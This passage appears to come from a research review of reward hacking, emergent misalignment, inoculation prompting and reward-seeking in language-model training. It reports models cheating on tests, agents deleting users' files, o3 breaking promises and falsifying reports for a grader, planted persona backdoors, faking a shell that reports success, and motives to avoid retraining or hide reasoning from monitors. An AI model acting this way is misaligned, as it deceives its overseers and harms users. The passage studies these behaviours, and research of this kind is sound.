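| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the code format, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. With the code format, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed GPT-4o's rate. Adding chats did far more to keep the problem from showing up in answers to ordinary questions than to remove it.

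In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and safe recipes without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model answered ordinary questions normally. But it gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none when the trip was a road trip instead. None of the safe recipes contained fish, so the training data had no counterexamples to teach the model that fish dishes should be safe.

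Likewise, if an agent deletes files, a thousand training conversations about respecting other people's work may do less to prevent this than a smaller set of tasks in which the agent has a command line, an unfinished job and someone else's files in the way. Anthropic's success with more varied safety training fits this explanation, as does OpenAI's later use of simulated users for its coding agents.

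Chat data can still reduce misalignment outside chats. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples, misaligned answers with the code format fell to 0.41%, far below the rates for the mixtures. The comparison does not show whether the order of training or the amount of chat data made the difference.

Choosing the right examples can also help. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared defences that a company could use when customers train its models on their own data. Dubiński and colleagues report that the best defence mixed in general examples that an aligned model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one would not. These examples somewhat resemble distinguishing levels, because the two kinds of model would behave differently on them. However, Dubiński and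 colleagues warn that any defence based on mixing data could leave misconduct that appears only in settings the added data does not cover.

### Inoculation prompting, step by step

Inoculation prompting leaves the hack in place and changes the instructions. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced it in the same month. In Anthropic's reinforcement-learning version, it works as follows:

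1. The trainer adds an instruction to each task that permits the hack, for example by explaining that the only aim is to pass the tests.
2. The model attempts the task with this instruction in its prompt. It earns reward if the tests pass, whether or not it cheated.
3. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, with the instruction still in the prompt.
4. The developer removes the instruction before testing or releasing the model.

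Hacking still predicts reward when the instructions permit it. But the model is then following instructions, so the reward no longer strengthens features involved in deception or disobedience.

The one-choice model can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the push towards cheating is 0.10, as in the file-deletion example. Suppose also that the model acts in bad faith in 80% of the episodes where it cheats and 10% of the others, and that bad faith itself has no effect on the score. The push towards bad faith is

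**0.10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07**

If permission to cheat lowers the rate of bad faith to 10% in the cheating episodes too, the push towards bad faith falls to zero, while the push towards cheating remains 0.10. A rule against cheating could instead increase the push towards bad faith, which would rise to 0.09 if every cheat then involved bad faith.

In Anthropic's experiment, prompts that encouraged hacking greatly reduced wider misconduct, while strict warnings against hacking led to the most misconduct. A warning delayed the cheating, as Jose (2026) notes in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, but the models eventually cheated anyway. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses inoculation when training Claude as a backstop for hacks that it fails to detect.

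Tan and colleagues propose a somewhat different mechanism, based on surprise. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, the model needs to change less to produce it, so training has less effect on its behaviour in general. In a toy test, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals, which the instruction had not mentioned.

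### What the instruction leaves behind

An inoculated model may still cheat. In Jose and Stastny's replication, models trained with permission to hack learned to hack, but scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never cheated. Inoculation might therefore keep a coding agent that deletes users' files from developing a wider disregard for users, but not stop it from deleting the files. It can also make a model learn the original bad behaviour sooner, since permission makes the model more likely to try it. In Golechha and colleagues' tests, models learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked them to.

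A second danger is that a cue can bring the misconduct back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a data set that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a request has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such requests. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated the persona in most training runs. When they restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. With a more precise inoculation prompt, the persona returned only in response to very similar wording.

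Anthropic's method differs from this experiment in two ways that probably make it safer. Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts rather than from examples written by another source, and it reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. They measured misaligned answers to general questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

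| Model | Training examples | Misaligned answers with the prompt restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, produced without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, with its reasoning | 3.1% |

Both changes helped, and GPT-4.1 no longer misbehaved in response to harmless or opposite versions of the prompt. However, these models imitated fixed examples rather than learning from reward, so the figures are only a rough guide to Anthropic's production training. Anthropic also tried rewriting completed episodes to include permission and training on them as examples. This did not prevent wider misconduct, especially in agentic tests.

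The hidden cues that trigger misconduct are hard to list in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more misconduct when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the original instruction. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to contexts marked by an invented word. Including the word in a prompt raised misalignment, often even alongside a statement that the word did not apply.

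Inoculation may work only because the model learns to misbehave when it sees a certain prompt, whatever the prompt means. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* reports that the irrelevant sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." suppressed misconduct about as well as an instruction to be evil. But it left a worse trigger, because four sentences the model had never seen in training brought the misconduct back just as strongly, although none of them affected an untrained model.

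*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers evidence that the meaning of the inoculation prompt also matters. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and relevant prompts worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present, which would be surprising if the prompt only acted as a switch for misaligned behavior. The prompt's meaning and its role as a switch may both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the training data.

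*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible way to repair the learned trigger. The researchers restore the inoculation prompt after training and teach the model to answer as it would without the prompt. This gives the model counterexamples to the trigger, but it requires the developer to know which prompts act as triggers.

### How precise the permission must be

A general permission may be too vague for complicated behaviour. Jose fine-tuned models on realistic reward hacks, such as plausible programs that secretly stored the expected answers in case the real method failed. Asking the model to "reward hack whenever you can" did little to prevent the spread. The only prompt that worked closely resembled the detailed instructions, including sample hacks, that Jose had used to generate the data. Jose thinks the model needs to recognise which behaviour the permission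 covers. A developer who already knows the hack in such detail could often fix the task instead.

Inoculation also depends on the model being able to produce the bad behaviour when asked. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* identifies three difficult cases: new capabilities, traits that are hard to elicit, and models without instruction training. It proposes training a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait instead of relying on a prompt.

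Jose and Stastny tried to give permission in advance, so that developers would not have to change the prompts during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on ordinary text mixed with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix vulnerabilities. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without the documents.

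The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. A second set of documents did create a new link. It associated reward hackers with judging actions by their consequences, and models that learned to hack became more likely to reason that way. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how the model will generalize when rewarded for it.

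### Cheating without wider misconduct

Other teams have found that models can learn to cheat often without behaving much worse in other ways. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also told the models not to use them. Other misbehavior varied by test. The most misaligned Olmo model trained on documents about hacks framed a colleague in 65% of tests, but misbehaved at most 5.5% of the time in each of the other three kinds of test reported.

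Some of that misconduct may not have come from cheating. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, with one run for each of six prompts. The results were unclear, and the highest rates on the blackmail and framing tests occurred with inoculation prompts.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding tasks and let them discover the hacks without hints or documents. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and both models also cheated more in unfamiliar tasks. Yet their scores on Anthropic's six misconduct tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

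The researchers then added a warning that hacking was a sign of a dangerously misaligned model. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but wider misconduct did not increase. This suggests that warnings do not always turn cheating into defiance, since this warning should otherwise have produced close to the worst misconduct. Jose also found that warnings did not increase misconduct when models learned from fixed examples.

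| Experiment | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Hints or documents | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints, with or without documents | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | By themselves | Almost none |

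### Why the results differ

The models may differ in how strongly they associate cheating with being a bad assistant. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude has a stronger association than many open models, and perhaps a firmer sense of its own character. If a model's sense of its character is weak, learning to cheat may not change it much. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yudelson and Ivanov made both of their models broadly misaligned by training them on insecure code.

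Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does, whereas training on examples makes it imitate whatever they contain. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) conclude that reinforcement learning therefore preserves some of a model's existing caution. They trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. Larger models were less likely to exploit these users when acting as a therapist, but more likely to do so as a general chatbot. Because the setting can reverse the effect of model size, a result from one model and one set of tasks may not carry over to others.

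Hints and documents could matter because they present the hacks as a single category with a bad reputation. A model that discovers the hacks one by one may instead learn them as separate useful tricks. However, GPT-OSS described its own behavior as cheating without any hints, and Jose and Stastny found a clear spread with hints and no documents.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of training on more varied hacks. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model can memorize three hacks without changing its character, and that more varied hacks would cause more misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied hacks and saw less misconduct. They suggest that variety might teach a model separate strategies, but they think Anthropic's tasks were probably at least as varied as theirs. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) also found that learned exploits carried over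 to new tasks only in "structured but limited ways".

Training details may affect what the tests detect. Golechha and colleagues sometimes penalized a model for drifting too far from the original. With a larger penalty, an Olmo model still cheated, but its written reasoning often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. It also showed less measured misconduct, though the researchers caution that misconduct is harder to detect when the reasoning is unfaithful.

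The published results may be a biased sample. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's report wrote that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks had failed and gone unpublished. Another asked whether Yudelson and Ivanov had tested the models with prompts resembling those used in training, where Dubiński and colleagues would expect hidden misconduct to appear. The replications therefore give good reason to doubt that learning to cheat always leads to broader misconduct, but they are weaker evidence that a particular model is safe.

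### Removing some of the hackable tasks

A developer who cannot fix all the faulty tasks might hope to dilute them with sound ones. Shen varied the share of tasks in which exceeding the request limit increased the reward, and measured how often the agent exceeded the limit and gained reward by doing so.

| Share of tasks where a violation paid | After the same amount of training | After further training |
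|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 81.3% | 95.8% |

Adding clean tasks delayed the cheating but did not prevent it. In these tasks, which made up 75% of the total, the instructions allowed more requests, so making them was legitimate and still earned reward. The clean tasks were not counterexamples, because making more requests lost no reward in them. The loss b in the break-even formula a/(a + b) was therefore zero, and no share of clean tasks below 100% could offset the incentive to cheat. Eshuijs and colleagues describe a similar result by Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to identify and exploit vulnerable users even when there were few of them.

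Removing only the easiest hacks is a different form of dilution, and its effect is less certain. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built partly to test this. Early results suggest the effect will vary between models. After training on examples of half the exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used about 25% of the unfamiliar ones without being asked, while Qwen 3 32B used fewer than 5%. When the researchers asked them to look for exploits, both models found about 35%.

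Harder tasks can also lead to more drastic hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one by replacing the computer's command-line program with a fake that always reported success. Removing the easy hacks may give a model more time to learn honest work, as in Geodesic's simulation, but the hacks that remain could do more damage.

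## Reward-seeking: a motive that varied training may strengthen

A reward-seeking model chooses its actions by working out what the grader (the program or model that scores its work) will reward. This strategy is more general than any single hack. Varied environments can remove narrow habits, such as always running to the right. But working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in every environment, so variety may not discourage it and might even strengthen it.

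A reward-seeking model may do any harm that it expects the grader to overlook, even though harm is not its aim. Suppose deleting a user's files adds 0.1 to a coding agent's score by saving time, and a grader that notices the deletion takes off 0.5. An agent that maximizes its expected score will delete the files whenever it puts the chance of detection below 20%. This agent would learn from penalties and counterexamples which kinds of task include a check on the files, and it could still delete them in the others.

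*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a late training version of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

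Reward-seeking and reward hacking often occur together, but a model can do either without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary written for OpenAI, explains that a model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped purely out of habit. A reward-seeker might also do its work honestly because it expects the grader to reward honest work.

### A proxy without counterexamples

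Most of the remedies so far depend on situations in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. If the proxy goal is reward itself, there are no such situations, because an agent that pursues reward perfectly gets the highest possible score everywhere. In CoinRun, an agent that wanted points would go for the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin would not reveal its motive. Choosing levels by regret would not help either, since this agent would have zero regret on every level.

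Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that the standard remedy of broadening the training data may fail. A real model sometimes loses reward because it guesses wrong about what its grader checks, but training may then only improve its guesses. It would learn, for example, that this grader checks for deleted files, and keep choosing its actions based on what it thinks graders check.

Even so, training need not produce reward-seekers. A model can learn to earn reward without thinking about reward, as the CoinRun agents presumably did. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking would prevail over other motives.

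### Two routes to reward

The toy model sorts every training episode into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In each environment,

**average reward = p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill**

Here p is the probability that the model takes the reward-seeking route. Reward-seeking skill is the average reward it earns on that route, and local skill is the average reward it earns on the other route. The word "local" reflects an assumption that the other route relies on habits suited to one environment, such as knowing where a particular project keeps its tests.

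All three quantities change during training. If reward-seeking earns more reward than the local route, p rises, much as the probability of a harmful act rises in the one-choice model. Both skills improve with practice, so the model improves slowly at a route it rarely takes. Each skill has its own learnability, which sets how much it improves with a given amount of practice. Both skills can eventually reach the maximum score.

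Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, it can still become dominant in a single environment in two ways. It may score higher from the start and become dominant before the local skill improves enough to match it. Or the two may start out equally good, but the reward-seeking skill improves so quickly that it scores higher despite getting little practice. If neither happens, the local skill matches reward-seeking's score while reward-seeking is still rare, and p stops rising.

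### Why more environments can tip the balance

When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. The toy model has separate settings for how well three things transfer: the habit of thinking about reward, the skill of getting reward that way, and local skills. Learning to guess what hidden tests check for could help in thousands of coding tasks, whereas knowing one project's layout helps only in that project.

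The one-choice formula gives a rough idea of the resulting race. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.4 more than the local route, and the local skill in each environment needs 500 updates of practice to close this gap. For simplicity, the gap stays at 0.4 until then. Suppose also that the tendency to seek reward transfers perfectly between environments and local skills do not transfer at all. With a step size of 1, the results are:

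| Reward-seeking at the start | Updates until it reaches half of episodes | Environments needed for it to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 1,000 | About 2,500 | Just over 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 25,000 | Just over 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 250,000 | Just over 500 |

In the first row, a model trained in only one environment masters the local skill after 500 updates, long before reward-seeking becomes common. If the trainer spreads the updates evenly over ten environments, each local skill gets a tenth of the practice, so the model needs 5,000 updates in total to master them all. Reward-seeking still takes only 2,500, because updates in every environment strengthen it.

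*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, the critical diversity rose as the starting probability of reward-seeking fell, and the relationship was roughly a straight line when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. The table shows a simple case, in which reward-seeking needs ten times as many environments to win if it starts out ten times rarer.

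*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in more complicated simulations with up to 10,000 environments, where starting skills varied and transfer was stronger between similar environments. The pattern held as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The simulations rescaled the distances between environments to keep the critical diversity manageable, so a developer can't use them to determine how many environments are too many.

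### What the toy model leaves out

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking already has an advantage. That is plausible if the grader has flaws that a model can find by reasoning, or if the instructions are vague and the grader's criteria are easier to guess. It is less plausible if the instructions are clear and the grader checks exactly what they ask for. The model must also be able to work out what the grader rewards, and the trainer must not penalize long reasoning so much that the penalty outweighs the reward gained by thinking about the grader.

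*Physics of RL* describes several other assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at one route does nothing for the other. A reward-seeking model still has to write code to score well on a coding task, so ordinary coding skill should help both routes. According to the post, accounting for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

One commenter objected that the model leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn and use. If reward-seeking mostly relies on local skills, the network might do better by improving those skills directly than by using computation to reason about the grader. But the same commenter pointed out that difficulty could also favor reward-seeking, since one general skill may be easier to learn than thousands of local ones. Another commenter thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and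 learn.

Reward-seeking may not be the only strategy that works in every environment. A commenter gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A motive could transfer widely too. A model that tries to do what the user wants can apply this aim in every environment, but the toy model counts it as part of the local route. If helping the user earned as much reward as reward-seeking and transferred as well, more environments would strengthen both, and the argument would no longer show that varied training favors reward-seeking. The case against varied training is therefore strongest where graders reward something other than what users want.

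A model might also learn no general motive. A large network that can easily recognize each environment may have enough capacity to learn a separate habit for each one. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that the outcome also depends on how much pressure the network is under to reuse the same internal mechanisms.

### A framework for the pressures on a trait

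In December 2026, Apollo Research published trait selection decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who developed it, predict that if total compute stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The comparison holds compute fixed because more training could increase reward-seeking even without more variety.

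The framework has a similar purpose to the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to language models and describe as a form of accounting. The equation attributes the change in a trait between two stages of training to what the training reinforced, but forecasting the rest of the run requires further assumptions about how the model will change. A prediction about diversity goes beyond accounting because it concerns what would have happened with a different set of environments.

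Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework in experiments across several training pipelines and models. But a framework can describe how traits change in each run without establishing that varied environments make large models seek reward. Establishing that would require training runs that differ only in how varied their environments are, and a reliable way to measure reward-seeking.

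### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed such a measurement. They define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards would be unreliable, because a capable model may not believe the prompt or may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the user's preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that.

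The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs through training, as follows:

1. They chose a pair of harmless alternatives. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
2. A language model wrote thousands of news articles, memos, papers and other documents. In some, graders rewarded comprehensions. In others, a different authority preferred loops. There were about 4,600 documents for each authority.
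3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

The difference is the grader gap:

**grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops**

If the rates are 90% and 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero means the grader and the other authority have about equal influence, and a negative gap means the other authority has more.

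The second authority is essential because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and start using them to please users. The researchers saw this inference in early trials. They used three alternatives to the grader: the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that they expected to matter least. The documents described what each authority preferred but not how AI systems responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

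To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurements correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the size of the trend varied between tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

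The method also worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. One set of documents said that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that graders reward finishing | Told that graders reward honesty | Gap |
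|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of these documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. It already acted as though finishing the task was what counted. The documents about honesty had a large effect, although they also said that the company's leaders preferred the task done. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

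Training a model to hack also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had independently trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. When Højmark and colleagues measured this model's preference for comprehensions, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap measures how much the grader's supposed taste in coding style influenced the model, not how often the model cheated. Learning to cheat on tests had apparently made the model more likely to follow graders' preferences, even on style. Højmark and colleagues found a much smaller change in a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had also trained to hack, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the hacking behavior less strongly.

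### More training or more varied training?

The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they provide little evidence about whether diversity is the cause. The researchers compared stages of a single run, with no matching run that used fewer kinds of environment. The later versions had trained for longer and were probably more capable and better at recognizing when something was grading them, and any of these changes could have increased the gap. The hacking experiments do not settle the question either, since they compare models with and without training in hacking.

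Reinforcement learning also does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo was less capable than o3 or had too little of this training, or because the o3 result depends on details of OpenAI's tasks.

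When reward-seeking develops, it may be limited to certain situations. Højmark and colleagues measured it mainly in coding, where they expected it to be strongest. They say that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on other habits in conversation. The Claude model that Qi and colleagues trained on faulty tasks fits this description, since it behaved badly only in situations that involved grading.

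To test the effect of diversity directly, researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total training and equally accurate graders, then measure each copy's grader gap. *Physics of RL* proposes a related experiment. Researchers would fine-tune a model to sometimes reason about reward, in environments where this helps. They would then check whether training on more environments lets reward-seeking take over from a lower starting level, as the toy model predicts.

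### Would a reward-seeker behave badly?

A model that seeks reward could still be safe to use. In a discussion below *Physics of RL*, its author says that a reward-seeker might behave "perfectly fine" in a new situation if it considers what a good grader would reward there. The honesty test offers some support for this: the late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed graders rewarded honesty. With accurate grading, a reward-seeker might also be easier to correct than a model that pursued something unrelated to its training.

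However, the good behaviour depends on a belief about grading. A coding agent at work on a customer's computer usually has no grader, and nobody can be sure what a reward-seeker will do when it realizes this. It might imagine a fair grader or one of the flawed ones used in training. If it imagines one that checks only whether the tests pass, it has no reason to avoid damaging the customer's files.

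The reason a model seeks reward matters too. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from those that seek it to protect another goal, for instance by preventing training from changing that goal. A model of the second kind has no reason to keep behaving well once graders can no longer affect what it cares about. Both kinds would side with the grader while it had influence, so the grader gap can't be used to distinguish them.

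Training could also favour several other motives in much the same way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that lead to behaviour training will reinforce. For example, a model might want to avoid being retrained, and so behave in whatever way it expects training not to change. Redwood considers it far from certain that such motives will arise, and expects real models to have less clear-cut versions of them. *Physics of RL* adds that its argument applies to any way of thinking that helps in enough environments, including seeking power as a means to other goals. An agent that tends to acquire extra permissions might finish more tasks of every kind. Varied tasks would then strengthen the tendency unless some of them penalised it.

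Power-seeking should be easier to counter than reward-seeking, because trainers can build tasks in which taking extra permissions loses reward. They cannot build tasks in which reward-seeking itself loses reward, but they can try to make thinking about the grader less useful.

### Varying or correcting the graders

The most direct approach is to make graders reward what users want. In the toy model, this could remove the initial advantage of reward-seeking, because following the instructions would earn just as much reward. Reward-seeking could still win if it improved faster with practice than following instructions did, and equal rewards would not discourage a model that already sought reward. But correcting the graders before training would remove one reason for reward-seeking to develop.

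Variety in graders could help or hurt, depending on what varies. If each environment's grader has a different flaw, no single hack works everywhere, but an agent can succeed in all of them by looking for the flaw, so this kind of variety would probably encourage reward-seeking. The trainer could instead vary the checks while always rewarding the intended behaviour. In the earlier file-deletion example, suppose the grader inspects the files in a random 30% of tasks and the agent cannot tell which ones. Deleting files then lowers the agent's average reward, because it gains 0.1 but loses 0.15 on average. That would protect files during training, but an agent that expects no inspection at a customer's office would still have a reason to delete files there.

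Training could also include false clues about the grader. One version of o3 added irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden file named grader.py checked for it. If the real score depended only on the user's request, a reward-seeker that trusted such files would lose reward. But a capable model might instead learn to ignore obvious clues and think harder about the real grader. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues tested already dismissed a grader's stated preference as a trap.

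One commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested rewarding models for staying on task and not trying to game the environment. This requires detecting when models reason about graders, which they do not always do in writing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Penalizing only written reasoning about graders might teach a model to hide that reasoning.

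Inoculation prompting is meant to help better motives compete with reward-seeking. If the instructions permit a hack, a model motivated to follow instructions can get as much reward as a reward-seeking one. Redwood Research thinks this could let models with aligned motives get close to the highest possible reward, while Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy that can still generalize badly.

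No one seems to have directly tested yet whether varied or corrected graders reduce reward-seeking. Jose and Stastny found that fixing loopholes prevented cheating, but they did not measure whether the model's other behaviour depended on its beliefs about graders. OpenAI's work on training beneficial traits has the same gap. A model that had come to value honesty would do better on the benchmarks, but so would one that had learned that graders usually reward honesty. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' measurement before and after such training could help distinguish the two.
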